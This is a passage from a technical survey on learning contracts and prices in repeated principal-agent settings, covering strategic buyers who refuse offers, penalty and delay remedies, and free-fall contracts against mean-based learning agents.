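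Han, Albert and Xu study this form of learning in *Learning in Online Principal-Agent Interactions* (2023). They aim to identify the agent's type and place no limit on the length of the menu, so their results are not directly comparable with the regret rates above. They leave open how to earn as much as possible while learning, and how much longer learning takes when the menu can contain only a few contracts. The method also works only if agents choose honestly, and an agent who expects its choice to affect later offers may have a reason to pick a different contract.

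Menus can also help a principal who has stopped learning. In *Regret-Minimizing Contracts*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2024) consider a principal who knows the agent's costs only to within a margin δ and must commit to one offer. Nothing is learned over time in their model, and "regret" means the largest possible gap between what the principal earns and what it could have earned by knowing the costs. A single contract can keep this gap to order √δ, and no menu or random choice of contracts improves on that order in the worst case. Halving the gap therefore takes cost estimates that are four times as precise. A menu does considerably better than a random contract in some cases and considerably worse in others.

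### What the principal has to see

Most of the difficulty comes from how little each round reveals, but in some settings the principal can learn more about each agent. For example, a music platform might run a trial with a sample of musicians and use the data to work out how much it would have earned from them under any revenue split.

Høgsgaard (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts*, proves that a principal in this position can find a share within ε of the best, with probability 1 − δ, from a sample of order ln(1/δ)/ε². The principal picks the share that would have earned the most on that sample. Earlier bounds included an extra logarithm of either 1/ε or the number of actions. Høgsgaard removes it using the fact that an agent's expected reward never falls as its share rises, so a small number of shares can represent all of them. An earlier lower bound shows that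 no method can succeed with a sample of lower order. The constant in the proof is in the thousands, and Høgsgaard made no attempt to reduce it.

With linear contracts, a principal who sees only outcomes needs about 1/ε³ rounds to reach the same average loss ε. For ε = 0.01, that is a million rounds, compared with 10,000 sampled agents, ignoring constants and logarithms. Similarly, a seller who sees only whether each buyer accepts needs about 1/ε³ rounds, while one who also learns each buyer's value needs about 1/ε².

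The difference is larger for general contracts. The table gives the regret for a million rounds and five outcomes, without constants or logarithms. The 2026 paper on binary actions attributes the results in the second and fourth rows to earlier work.

| Contracts | What the principal sees each round | Regret grows like | At T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with payments up to 1 | The outcome | T^(5/6) | 100,000 |
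| Any, with payments up to 1 | The agent's full type, after making the offer | √(5T) | 2,200 |
| Linear | The outcome | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Linear | The exact expected profit of the contract | log log T | 4 |

A principal who knows an agent's type can work out what any other contract would have earned from that agent, so each round gives information about every contract.

At the other extreme, a principal might see only its profit, which doesn't always identify the outcome. For example, an outcome worth 0.5 with a payment of 0.1 and an outcome worth 0.4 with no payment both leave a profit of 0.4. Zhu and colleagues' algorithm needs only the profit, while Ai and colleagues' simulators also require the outcome. In most jobs this is no extra burden, because the principal has to identify the outcome before it can pay for it.

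## Agents who refuse an offer to get a better one later

The learning methods described so far rely on agents who consider only the current offer. This is reasonable when each agent appears once, but many sellers and employers deal with the same agent repeatedly. An advertiser may buy thousands of page views a day through one exchange, and each offer it accepts or refuses can change the prices it sees later.

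Suppose a buyer values each page view at 0.8, and the seller starts by asking 0.5. If the buyer accepts, the seller keeps the price at 0.5 for good. If the buyer refuses, the seller drops it to 0.25 for good. Accepting earns the buyer 0.3 in every round, while refusing earns nothing in the first round and 0.55 in every later round.

The better choice depends on the buyer's *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. A gain in the next round is worth γ times as much to the buyer as the same gain now. The factor can reflect impatience or the probability that the buyer will still be in the market next round. Over a long series of rounds, accepting is worth 0.3/(1 − γ) and refusing is worth 0.55γ/(1 − γ), so refusing is better when γ is above 0.3/0.55 = 6/11 (about 0.55).

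| Discount factor | Value of accepting | Value of refusing | Buyer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.24 | Accept |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | Accept |
| 0.9 | 3.00 | 4.95 | Refuse |
| 0.99 | 30.0 | 54.5 | Refuse |

A buyer who cares about the future therefore halves the seller's revenue with one refusal. The seller cannot tell this buyer from an honest one who values the good at 0.4.

### Why ordinary regret misses the loss

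A bandit algorithm such as UCB does no better here. Amin and colleagues consider a buyer who accepts only prices below some very small amount. Higher prices earn nothing, so the algorithm settles on low ones, and a better learner does so sooner. Suppose the buyer with a value of 0.8 accepts only prices up to 0.1. Over 10,000 rounds the seller earns about 1,000, as much as the best fixed price would have earned given those answers. Its ordinary regret is therefore close to zero, although an honest buyer would have paid nearly 8,000.

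They therefore use *strategic regret*, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would earn from an honest buyer. The seller announces its algorithm in advance, and the buyer responds with the strategy that gives it the highest total discounted gain. This buyer can work out the consequences of every answer, unlike one who learns by trial and error.

### Why the buyer has to discount

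How well the seller can do depends on the buyer's horizon,

T_γ = 1 + γ + γ² + … ,

with one term for each round. It measures how many rounds effectively matter to the buyer. When there are many rounds, it is close to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. A buyer who does not discount at all has a horizon of T, the full number of rounds.

Amin and colleagues prove that every algorithm has strategic regret of at least T_γ/12 against some buyer. If the buyer does not discount, regret therefore grows in proportion to T, and the seller never learns to earn what it could from an honest buyer. The proof reduces the whole series of rounds to a single sale.

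1. Take any pricing algorithm. For each possible value b, work out which prices a buyer with that value would see and accept when playing its best strategy.
2. Now sell a single item. Ask the buyer to state a value b, pick one round at random from the history for b, and apply that round's price and decision. Each round's weight is proportional to the buyer's discount for it.
3. The buyer has no reason to lie. Stating a false value b gives it the same average payoff as imitating a buyer with value b in the repeated game, which cannot be better than its own best strategy.
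4. In a single sale, no honest method can collect nearly the full value from every buyer. A price of 0.5, for example, loses 0.5 from a buyer with a value of 1 and nearly 0.5 from one just below 0.5.

Drawing the price at random reduces the worst loss in step 4, but even the best random price leaves it at 1/e, or about 0.37. The proof uses the weaker bound of 0.1. The seller therefore loses at least 0.1 per round, on average, over the T_γ rounds that matter to the buyer. The seller cannot recover this loss in the rounds that the buyer discounts, because the total gain from the buyer's best strategy is at least as large undiscounted as discounted.

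The seller can still learn the demand curve by drawing every price at random, because the buyer's answers then do not affect later prices and the buyer has no reason to lie. But once the seller uses what it has learned to set prices, the buyer adjusts its answers. Economists had already found the same limit for sellers who base prices on past purchases, even when those sellers know how buyers' values are distributed.

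Buyers often discount the future more than sellers do. Advertising for a film is almost worthless long after the release, and an advertiser who wants to reach people who have just looked at its products cannot wait long. With a horizon of 100 rounds, the lower bound is only about 8, which leaves room for good algorithms.

### Cutting the price slowly

The simplest remedy, also from Amin and colleagues, is to start at the highest price and multiply it by a factor slightly below 1 after each refusal. Once the buyer accepts a price, the seller never changes it. The buyer has to give up many purchases to get a much lower price. For 10,000 rounds the recommended factor is 100/101, and a buyer with a value of 0.8 then behaves as follows.

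| Buyer | Refusals | Final price | Seller's loss, out of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 23 | 0.795 | 64 |
| γ = 0.9 | 32 | 0.727 | 750 |
| γ = 0.99 | 92 | 0.400 | 4,030 |

Regret is at most of order T_γ√T, so the method works only if the buyer's horizon is much shorter than √T. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2014) proves that no schedule of falling prices can achieve regret below order √T, even against honest buyers, because small price cuts delay the first sale and large ones risk ending well below the buyer's value.

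### Repeating the price that the buyer refused

Kleinberg and Leighton's search for a single unknown value needs far fewer refusals, but a strategic buyer can easily mislead it. Mohri and Muñoz Medina add a penalty for refusals. When the buyer refuses a price, the seller keeps offering it until the buyer has refused it r times, then moves to a lower one. If the buyer accepts during these repeated offers, the search continues as if the buyer had accepted at once.

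In the first example, a buyer who refuses 0.5 now has to wait r rounds for the price of 0.25. Refusing benefits this buyer only if γ^r is above 6/11, so a wait of six rounds deters refusal for γ = 0.9, and 61 rounds for γ = 0.99. But a buyer who values the good at 0.51 gives up only 0.01 per round by refusing, so deterring this buyer takes 31 rounds even for γ = 0.9.

Longer penalties cost the seller more when a refusal is honest, because the seller loses r sales instead of one. The best penalty balances this loss against the remaining gain from lying. For a value of 0.8, γ = 0.9 and 10,000 rounds, it is about 74 rounds, which gives a regret bound of about 340, compared with about 3,200 for the slow price cuts. In general, regret is of order T_γ log T log log T, but the seller has to know an upper limit on γ to choose the penalty.

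In simulations, regret with the penalty was far lower than with slow price cuts, even when neither algorithm was given γ. The simulated buyers could lie only by consistently acting as if they had a lower value, chosen from a grid in steps of 0.03, while a real buyer has many other ways to mislead the seller.

### When the seller does not know how long the buyer will stay

The penalty also has to be longer when there are more rounds, and a seller often cannot know the number of rounds, T. Suppose the seller offers 0.5 up to 74 times, then drops to 0.25 and never asks more than 0.5 again. If γ = 0.9, a buyer with a value of 0.5001 still prefers to refuse, because accepting would earn it at most 0.0001 per round. The seller then loses at least 0.0001 in every round, which adds up to at least 1 after 10,000 rounds and at least 10,000 after 100 million, so regret grows in proportion to T.

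Drutsa (2017), in *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions*, describes two ways to avoid this. The existing algorithm PRRFES can later return to a price the buyer refused and go above it, so one lie does not limit the price forever. Its regret is of order log log T, as in the search with honest buyers, but prices that fall and then rise may confuse the buyer. Drutsa modifies PRRFES so that it never lowers its price and still has regret of order log log T, under mild conditions on how the buyer discounts. Both rates leave out a factor that grows with the buyer's horizon.

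*Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019) extends the result to auctions. It converts a single-buyer algorithm into one for several returning bidders, each with a fixed value, and again obtains regret of order log log T.

### Waiting before using an answer

Penalties reduce sales because the seller must keep offering a price that the buyer may truly be unwilling to pay. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) show in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* that the seller can instead wait before using each answer. (In a Stackelberg game, one party commits to an action and the other then responds.) The method applies to principals in general, including a defender protecting several targets from an attacker.

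If the principal ignores each answer for D rounds, a lie affects only offers made at least D rounds later. If the agent can gain at most 1 per round, everything it could gain from the lie is worth at most

γ^D / (1 − γ)

today. The agent will therefore never give up more than this amount in the current round. To keep it below 0.01, the principal has to wait 66 rounds if γ = 0.9 and 917 rounds if γ = 0.99. A buyer with a value of 0.8 might then still refuse a price of 0.795, but not one of 0.78. The principal also needs a learning method that tolerates errors of this size.

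For a buyer with a fixed value, the method is a cautious form of halving the interval.

1. Keep an interval that must contain the value. Set ε to a quarter of its length and offer the price in the middle.
2. For the next T_γ ln(T_γ/ε) rounds, offer a price that earlier tests have shown to be safely below the value.
3. If the buyer accepted the test price, move the lower end of the interval to ε below that price. If the buyer refused, move the upper end to ε above it.
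4. Go back to step 1 until the interval is shorter than 1/T, then offer a price just below its lower end for good.

For a buyer with a value of 0.8 and γ = 0.9, the first four tests could go like this.

| Test price | ε | Answer | Interval afterwards | Price while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | Accepts | 0.25 to 1 | 0 for 37 rounds |
| 0.63 | 0.19 | Refuses | 0.25 to 0.81 | 0 for 40 rounds |
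| 0.53 | 0.14 | Accepts | 0.39 to 0.81 | 0.06 for 43 rounds |
| 0.60 | 0.11 | Accepts | 0.50 to 0.81 | 0.25 for 46 rounds |

The second answer is a lie, but the seller allowed for it, so the interval still contains the true value. The seller loses about 120 in these 170 rounds, mostly by selling too cheaply while it waits. Later losses shrink as the interval narrows, and total regret is of order log T + T_γ log T_γ.

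The table compares the methods for a fixed value, a million rounds and a horizon of 100, leaving out constants.

| Method | Regret grows like | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Slow price cuts | T_γ √T | 100,000 |
| Repeating refused prices | T_γ log T log log T | 6,000 |
| PRRFES | T_γ log T_γ log log T | 2,000 |
| Waiting before using answers | log T + T_γ log T_γ | 500 |
| Lower bound | T_γ + log log T | 100 |

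For short horizons, PRRFES has the better rate, because log log T grows more slowly than log T.

### Buyers whose values vary

If the buyer's value changes at random from round to round, the seller has to estimate a demand curve from answers that may be dishonest. Amin and colleagues divide time into phases. Each phase starts with test rounds, and the seller then uses the price that did best in them. The test rounds also discourage lying, because a buyer who lies has to give up good purchases throughout the tests to improve the price in the rest of the phase. With a million rounds and a horizon of 100, the regret is of order 2,900, ignoring logarithms.

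Haghtalab and colleagues use about T^(1/4) prices and offer the remaining ones in rotation. They drop a price only when answers at least D rounds old show that it is worse than another, and they widen the margins of error to allow for small lies. The regret is of order √T + T_γ, up to logarithms, so the agents' patience adds to the regret from learning demand instead of multiplying it. In the same example, the regret is about 1,100.

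If the seller does not know γ, it can run several copies of the algorithm in parallel, each with twice the delay of the one before. The copies with long enough delays give reliable estimates, and the seller combines their ranges of plausible values. For varying values, this adds only logarithmic factors to the regret.

Similar results hold when prices depend on customer features. *Incentive-aware Contextual Pricing with Non-parametric Market Noise* (2019) gives a method with regret of order √T against strategic buyers, compared with T^(2/3) for an earlier method. It does not assume a particular shape for the noise in buyers' values. *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing* (2025) considers several buyers who might, for example, bid too low for days to bring the price down. Its guarantee holds for the worst combination of self-interested strategies.

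### Workers who hold back effort

An agent paid a share of the results can mislead the principal by working less when the share is low, so that the principal raises it. When a task can only succeed or fail, choosing a share is equivalent to choosing a price, so Zuo can apply the delayed method of Haghtalab and colleagues to linear contracts.

The delay has to be longer than in pricing because an agent loses very little by working slightly less. Suppose effort a costs the agent a²/2. An agent who works 0.01 below its best response loses 0.01²/2 = 0.00005, while a buyer who refuses a price 0.01 below its value loses 0.01. If γ = 0.9, keeping the shortfall below 0.01 takes a delay of 116 rounds, compared with 66 in pricing.

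Zuo assumes that the cost of effort curves upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount, since otherwise the agent could hold back a lot of effort without losing anything. If profit also has a single smooth peak, regret is of order √(T log T), as with myopic agents, plus a term of roughly T_γ (log T)². The same idea works for contracts with a separate payment for each outcome, under the previous section's diminishing-returns assumptions. The principal only has to wait between testing the shares and calculating a contract from the results.

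### Waiting and misreporting

Buyers can also get a lower price by waiting or by changing the information the seller uses to set it, and these two tactics call for different remedies.

| Behaviour | How the buyer gains | What it costs the buyer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing an acceptable price | The seller underestimates its value and charges less for later purchases | The purchases it gives up | Penalties or delays |
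| Waiting | It buys the same item later at a lower price | The delay | Planning the sequence of prices |
| Misreporting features | It gets a lower price at once | The cost of changing the features | Correcting for the change |

Mashiah, Attias and Mansour (2022), in *Learning Revenue Maximization using Posted Prices for Stochastic Strategic Patient Buyers*, study buyers who can wait for a lower price. Each buyer appears once, wants one item, and has a value for it and a number of days it can wait. The seller commits to a sequence of prices, which every buyer sees from its day of arrival.

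A best sequence of fixed prices need never rise, because nobody would buy at a higher price when they could have bought earlier for less. Buyers therefore wait until their last possible day. Lowering the price over time can help the seller if impatient buyers have higher values. Suppose half the buyers value the item at 1 and need it today, while the others value it at 0.4 and can wait until tomorrow. Charging 1 today and 0.4 tomorrow earns 0.7 per buyer on average, while the best single price earns 0.5. If the first group could also wait, everyone would pay 0.4. Charging more for same-day delivery works in the same way. If patience is unrelated to value, a single price is best for a broad class of value distributions.

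The seller can learn a good sequence with regret of order √(ŵT), up to logarithms, where T is the number of buyers and ŵ is the longest time that any buyer will wait. For 10,000 buyers who wait up to four days, that is about 200. Random sequences can earn more, but regret against the best of them is of order T^(2/3) ŵ^(4/3), or about 2,900. In this model the seller sees each past buyer's value and patience. A seller who sees only the day of purchase has less information, since a buyer who does not buy on the first day may be waiting.

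Penalties and delays do not prevent buyers from misreporting their features, because a buyer who misreports gains immediately. Suppose a seller sets its price at half of a score based on the buyer's features. Lowering the score by z saves the buyer z/2 but takes effort the buyer values at z², so the buyer's best choice is z = 0.25. Everyone who buys then pays 0.125 less than the seller intended, and this gap does not shrink as the seller makes more sales.

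*Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (2023) proves that a seller who takes such features at face value has regret that grows in proportion to T, as it would if prices were set at random, even with evenly distributed noise in buyers' values. Under the same assumptions, the paper develops policies that account for the manipulation and have regret that grows more slowly than T. In the example, a seller who knows what changing the score costs can add 0.25 to each reported score. Buyers still lower their scores by 0.25, because each further reduction saves them as much as before, but they now pay the intended price.

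### What the seller has to promise

All the remedies for strategic refusal assume that the seller announces its algorithm and sticks to it. Coase's 1972 conjecture illustrates why this commitment matters. It holds that a monopolist selling a durable good, such as a car or an appliance, loses its market power if it cannot commit to future prices and its buyers are patient.

Suppose buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each buyer wants one item, and the seller has no costs. A seller that could promise to charge 0.5 forever would earn 0.25 per buyer. But after selling at 0.5, it could earn more by lowering the price to 0.25 for the remaining buyers. A buyer with a value of 0.6 who expects this would gain 0.1 by buying now and 0.35 by waiting, so it waits if its discount factor is above 0.29. The seller then has to start at a lower price.

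With two rounds, the solution is simple. Let w be the lowest value at which a buyer buys in the first round. The seller will charge w/2 in the second round. A buyer with value w must be equally happy to buy now or later, so the first price is w(1 − γ/2), where γ is the discount factor of both seller and buyers. The seller therefore chooses w to maximise

w(1 − γ/2)(1 − w) + γw²/4.

For γ = 0.9, the best w is 0.85, with prices of 0.47 and 0.42. The seller earns 0.233, or 93% of what it would earn if it could commit.

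Rawat calculates the outcome for longer sales. The table shows how much of the revenue with commitment the seller keeps.

| Discount factor | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 50 rounds | 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 62% | 48% | 48% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 92% | 63% | 23% |

With 200 rounds and a discount factor of 0.99, the seller has to start at a price of 0.115, and the price ends near zero. This seller knows the demand curve exactly, so it loses money only because it cannot commit to future prices. Renting the good instead of selling it can help. Bulow showed in 1982 that a monopolist prefers renting in one version of the problem.

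A learning seller faces the same temptation. With γ = 0.99, it has to keep offering a refused price of 0.5 for 61 rounds to deter the buyer in the first example. If the buyer's value is 0.3, the seller could earn 15 by breaking its promise and selling at 0.25 in each of the 60 remaining rounds. A buyer with a value of 0.8 who expects the seller to lower the price will also refuse, so the penalty no longer deters that buyer.

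The seller must also promise not to take advantage of honest answers. Suppose the buyer in the first example expects the price to rise to 0.8 after it accepts 0.5, while refusing still lowers the price to 0.25 for good. Accepting then earns the buyer 0.3 only once, so refusing is better for any discount factor above 0.35, compared with 0.55 before.

The seller must also promise to wait before using an agent's response, because it would prefer to use each one immediately. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest that a third party could collect the responses and release them to the seller only after a delay. An advertising exchange could do this for publishers if advertisers trust it.

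The lower bound of Amin and colleagues applies even to sellers who keep every promise, so commitment does not remove the need for buyers to discount the future. If a buyer does not discount, a seller can do no better in the worst case than to repeat the best single sale and ignore the buyer's past answers.

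## Agents who are themselves learning

The strategic buyers in the previous section could work out how each refusal would change later prices. Many agents know much less. An advertiser often cannot see how a search engine sets its minimum price, and a new employee does not know which results a manager will reward. Such agents try different actions and repeat the ones that have worked.

Economists and computer scientists usually describe learning agents by their regret, the measure that earlier sections applied to the principal. A *no-regret* agent earns almost as much as its best single action would have earned over the same rounds, and the shortfall grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) cites a study of Bing's advertising auctions in which most bidders' behavior was consistent with this description.

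A principal who repeats one offer gains nothing from the agent's ignorance, because a no-regret agent eventually settles on its best response. The principal can gain by changing the offer, by an amount that depends on how the agent learns. Many standard algorithms, including Exp3, are *mean-based*, meaning that they rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is clearly below that of another. Formally, if an action's total payoff trails another's by more than γT, the agent picks it with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks to zero as T grows. Such an agent reacts slowly when an action that used to pay well stops paying.

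### Giving the item away and then overcharging

In an example from Braverman and colleagues, a buyer's value changes at random and is 0.25 in half of the rounds, 0.5 in a quarter and 1 in a quarter. The buyer keeps a separate record for each value. In each round it either bids for the item or stays out, and it learns the price only after bidding. With 12,000 rounds, the best fixed price earns the seller 3,000.

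Suppose the seller instead gives the item away for 6,000 rounds and then charges 1.

| Buyer's value | Bids until round | Total paid | Buyer's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 12,000 | 1,500 | 0 |
| 1 | 12,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

The seller earns 4,000. When the value is 0.5, the buyer pays twice the item's value throughout the second half, because its gains from the free rounds still make bidding look better than staying out. The buyer has no regret in the formal sense, since neither always bidding nor never bidding would have earned it more than zero.

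The seller can collect almost the full 6,000 that the items are worth to the buyer by offering more bids, each with its own period of free items and high prices. The same scheme works for any distribution of values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to several mean-based buyers.

These schemes work only if buyers are willing to bid more than their value. If a buyer never does, the seller can still gain by lowering the minimum bid over time. In the example, the seller could accept only bids of 0.5 for the first 4,000 rounds and then also accept bids of 0.25, with winners paying their bids. A buyer with a value of 1 gains 0.5 per round by bidding 0.5 from the start. Bidding 0.25 would gain the buyer 0.75 per round, but only from round 4,000, so the total gain from the lower bid does not catch up until round 12,000. The seller earns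 3,500.

A seller who lowers minimum bids over time can earn any multiple of the best fixed price's revenue, but may still earn far less than the items' full value. For one family of value distributions with a maximum of H, the best fixed price earns 1, falling minimum bids earn about ln ln H, and the full value is about ln H. When H is a million, falling minimum bids earn about 2.6 and the full value is about 13.8, ignoring constants.

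### Generous pay followed by none

*Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler scheme for contracts. In its example, success is worth 1 to the principal. High effort costs the agent 1/2 and always succeeds, medium effort costs 1/6 and succeeds half the time, and no effort always fails.

A fixed share of 1/3 induces medium effort, and one of 2/3 induces high effort. Either share earns the principal 1/3 per round, or 4,000 over 12,000 rounds. Suppose the principal instead pays very slightly more than 2/3 for 6,000 rounds and then pays nothing. The table shows the total the agent would have earned by taking each action in every round.

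| Round | Medium effort | High effort | No effort | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | Medium effort |
| 9,000 | 500 | −500 | 0 | Medium effort |
| 12,000 | 0 | −2,000 | 0 | The job ends |

Once pay stops, the agent loses 1/2 per round at high effort but only 1/6 at medium effort, so it drops to medium. It then works unpaid for 6,000 rounds, until it has lost its accumulated gain. The principal earns 2,000 in the first half and 3,000 in the second, and the total of 5,000 is a quarter more than any fixed contract would earn.

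Guruganesh and colleagues prove that no sequence of linear contracts earns more against a mean-based agent than the best *free-fall contract*, which puts all the pay at the beginning and then offers nothing. A mean-based agent responds to the average share it has been offered so far, so the principal can spread or bunch payments without changing the agent's effort, as long as the average stays within the range for that effort. If a sequence still pays something while the average is falling, the principal can move those payments to when the agent is on the border between two levels of effort, where a tiny extra payment secures the higher level. Repeating this step moves all the pay to the beginning. The best free-fall contract starts and ends with an average share at which the agent is indifferent between two actions, so the principal only has to compare pairs of such shares.

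The result also holds for other contracts if the principal only scales all the payments together, but it fails when the principal can change each payment separately. In an example with four actions and four outcomes, the best free-fall contract earns at most 0.753 per round, and another sequence of contracts earns at least 0.764. Guruganesh and colleagues do not know whether any algorithm can compute the best sequence in general.

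### When the agent gains too

The agent in the example ends with nothing, as it would have with a fixed share of 1/3. With a fixed share of 2/3, it would have gained 2,000. In general, a mean-based agent earns about what it would have earned by responding optimally to the average contract over the whole job. It therefore does better under a free fall than under the best fixed contract if the free fall ends at a higher average share.

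Here is a case where this happens over 9,000 rounds.

| Effort | Chance of success | Cost | Smallest share that induces it | Principal's profit per round at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.12 | 0.012 | 10% | 0.108 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.052 | 50% | 0.100 |
| High | 1.00 | 0.772 | 90% | 0.100 |

The best fixed share is 10%, which earns the principal 972 and the agent nothing. If the principal instead pays 90% for 5,000 rounds and then nothing, the agent exerts high effort and then medium effort. The principal earns 500 + 800 = 1,300, while the agent gains 640 and then loses 208, for a net gain of 432. High effort creates far more value, but a principal limited to one contract would have to give away almost all of that value. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that both sides' gains over the best fixed contract can be arbitrarily large, and that this does not depend on exact numbers.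 By contrast, a mean-based buyer is left with almost nothing when the seller uses its best scheme.

### Learning rules that protect the agent

Braverman and colleagues protect the buyer by having it also compare its results with what it would have earned by bidding as it does when its value is lower. In their example, a buyer with a value of 0.5 would notice that it stops bidding at round 8,000 when its value is 0.25. Copying that behavior would have left it 500 better off and cut the seller's revenue from 4,000 to 3,000, the revenue from the best fixed price. They prove that no scheme beats the best fixed price by an amount proportional to T against a buyer that follows this rule.

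For contracts, the corresponding rule is *no swap regret*, which means the agent could not have done noticeably better by replacing one action with another every time it took that action. In the first contract example, replacing medium effort with no effort would have saved the agent 1,000, so an agent with no swap regret would not have kept working unpaid. Against such agents, no sequence of contracts does noticeably better than the best fixed one. This protection can also cost the agent money, as in the second example, where it would leave the agent with nothing instead of 432.

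### How much depends on knowing when the job ends

Only the principal needs to know how long the job will last. For example, the principal might plan the first free-fall contract for 12,000 rounds and keep paying nothing if the job runs longer.

| Rounds the job lasts | Profit from the free-fall contract | Profit from the best fixed contract |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 9,000 | 3,500 | 3,000 |
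| 12,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| 15,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 24,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 |

The principal earns the extra profit by letting the average share fall, but the share can only fall so far, and raising it again costs the principal at least as much as the next fall would bring in. The principal therefore can't stay 10% ahead of the best fixed contract at every possible end date, because that would require lowering the average forever.

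Guruganesh and colleagues prove that if the job may last anywhere between T and γT rounds, no strategy, even a randomized one, can guarantee a given percentage lead at every length once γ is large enough. For any fixed γ, some lead can still be guaranteed if one would be possible with a known end date, but the guaranteed lead shrinks as γ grows.

### When the best fixed offer is the wrong benchmark

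Dütting and colleagues describe the usual benchmark for learning contracts as the best single contract in hindsight. This benchmark is too low when the agent is mean-based and the end date is known. In the first contract example, a principal who earned 4,500 would beat the benchmark by 500, a regret of −500, but still miss 500 of the available profit.

The benchmark also assumes that each agent's response to a different contract would not have depended on earlier rounds. An agent who learns over time responds to the whole history, so the principal cannot judge a different contract one round at a time. The minimax rate of Ai and colleagues therefore covers only new agents whose responses do not depend on past offers.

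The benchmark becomes reasonable again if the agent has no swap regret or the principal is very uncertain about when the job will end. It is also reasonable in zero-sum games, where a no-regret learner limits its opponent's extra gain to the learner's own regret, which is small compared with T. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies how much of this extra gain an opponent can collect if it knows the game and the learning rule. The learners studied include most mean-based algorithms, and a step size η controls how strongly a learner reacts to past payoffs.

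A learner with a small step size η keeps playing bad actions for a long time, which gives its opponent a gain of order 1/η. A learner with a large step size is easy to lead back and forth between actions, which in most games gives the opponent a gain of order ηT over T rounds. Over a million rounds, the learner can lose on the order of 100,000 with a step size of 0.1 or 0.00001, but only about 1,000, or √T, with a step size of 0.001. Sales and jobs usually create value for both sides, so this limit on the opponent's gain does not apply to them directly.

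### Paying an agent to try particular options

The principal's task is easier when it can see which action the agent takes and pay for that action directly. For example, an electricity company might pay a firm that pools home batteries to reserve a certain amount of capacity. In these *principal-agent bandit games*, each of the agent's K actions gives one reward to the agent and another to the principal. The principal offers a payment for an action, the agent chooses an action, and the principal sees the choice and its own reward but never the agent's.

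*Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the agent knows its own rewards. The smallest payment that gets the agent to take another action is then the reward it loses by leaving its favourite one.

| Action | Agent's reward | Principal's reward | Smallest payment | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
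| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The best choice for the principal is always the action with the highest combined reward, here B.

1. For each action, find the smallest payment by repeated halving. If the agent takes B for 0.5 but not for 0.25, the answer lies in between. For 10,000 rounds this takes 14 offers per action.
2. Add 1/T to each payment so that the agent is never indifferent.
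3. Run a standard bandit algorithm such as UCB, treating the principal's reward minus the payment as the result of each action.

The regret is of order √(KT log T), almost the same as if the principal could choose the actions itself. When d features describe the actions, the regret is of order d√T log T.

Halving fails if the agent is still learning, because a refusal may be a mistake. *When the Agent Learns Too* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) instead looks for the set of rewards that best explains all the agent's past choices. The principal sometimes offers random payments to learn more, and otherwise pays the estimated minimum plus a safety margin. They assume the agent's chance of choosing wrongly in round t is at most of order √(log t / t). The regret over T rounds is about T^(11/12), measured against a principal who knows all the average rewards and faces an agent who knows them too.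 At that rate, reducing the average loss to 0.01 would take about 10²⁴ rounds, ignoring constants.

*Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (Liu and Ratliff, 2024) lowers this rate and allows for a less capable agent, who picks the action with the highest sum of average reward so far and payment. The right payment for an action now changes whenever the agent tries something. After n trials of an action, one more can move the agent's average for it by at most 1/(n + 1), so the right payments change less as trials accumulate. The algorithm therefore occasionally pays the agent to take inferior actions, which makes later searches for the right payment easier. If the agent also experiments on its own, the algorithm repeats each search several times and uses the median result to decide which actions to keep.

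The table leaves out the number of actions, constants and logarithms.

| Agent | Regret grows like | At T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its rewards | √T | 1,000 |
| Follows its averages and never experiments | √T | 1,000 |
| Follows its averages and sometimes experiments | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Chooses correctly apart from rarer and rarer mistakes, method of Dogan and colleagues | T^(11/12) | 316,000 |
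| The same agent, method of Liu and Ratliff | √T | 1,000 |

Liu and Ratliff's benchmark changes from round to round. It is the profit from the smallest payment that would get the agent to take the desired action given the agent's current averages, even if those averages are wrong. If the agent underrates an action by 0.2, the payment has to make up the difference, and the benchmark profit already has that 0.2 subtracted as an unavoidable expense.

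### Supplying a retailer who is learning demand

A supplier also faces changing responses when it sets wholesale prices for a shop that is still learning how much it can sell. The shop orders stock before it sees demand. If unsold stock is worthless, the best order is the amount that covers demand with probability 1 − w/s, where w is the wholesale price and s the retail price.

Suppose the retail price is 10, each unit costs the supplier 2 to make, and weekly demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Over five weeks the shop has seen demand of 30, 35, 45, 50 and 90, and it treats these five values as the whole distribution.

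| Wholesale price | Order after five weeks | Supplier's profit | Order once the shop knows demand | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 135 | 50 | 150 |
| 7 | 35 | 175 | 30 | 150 |
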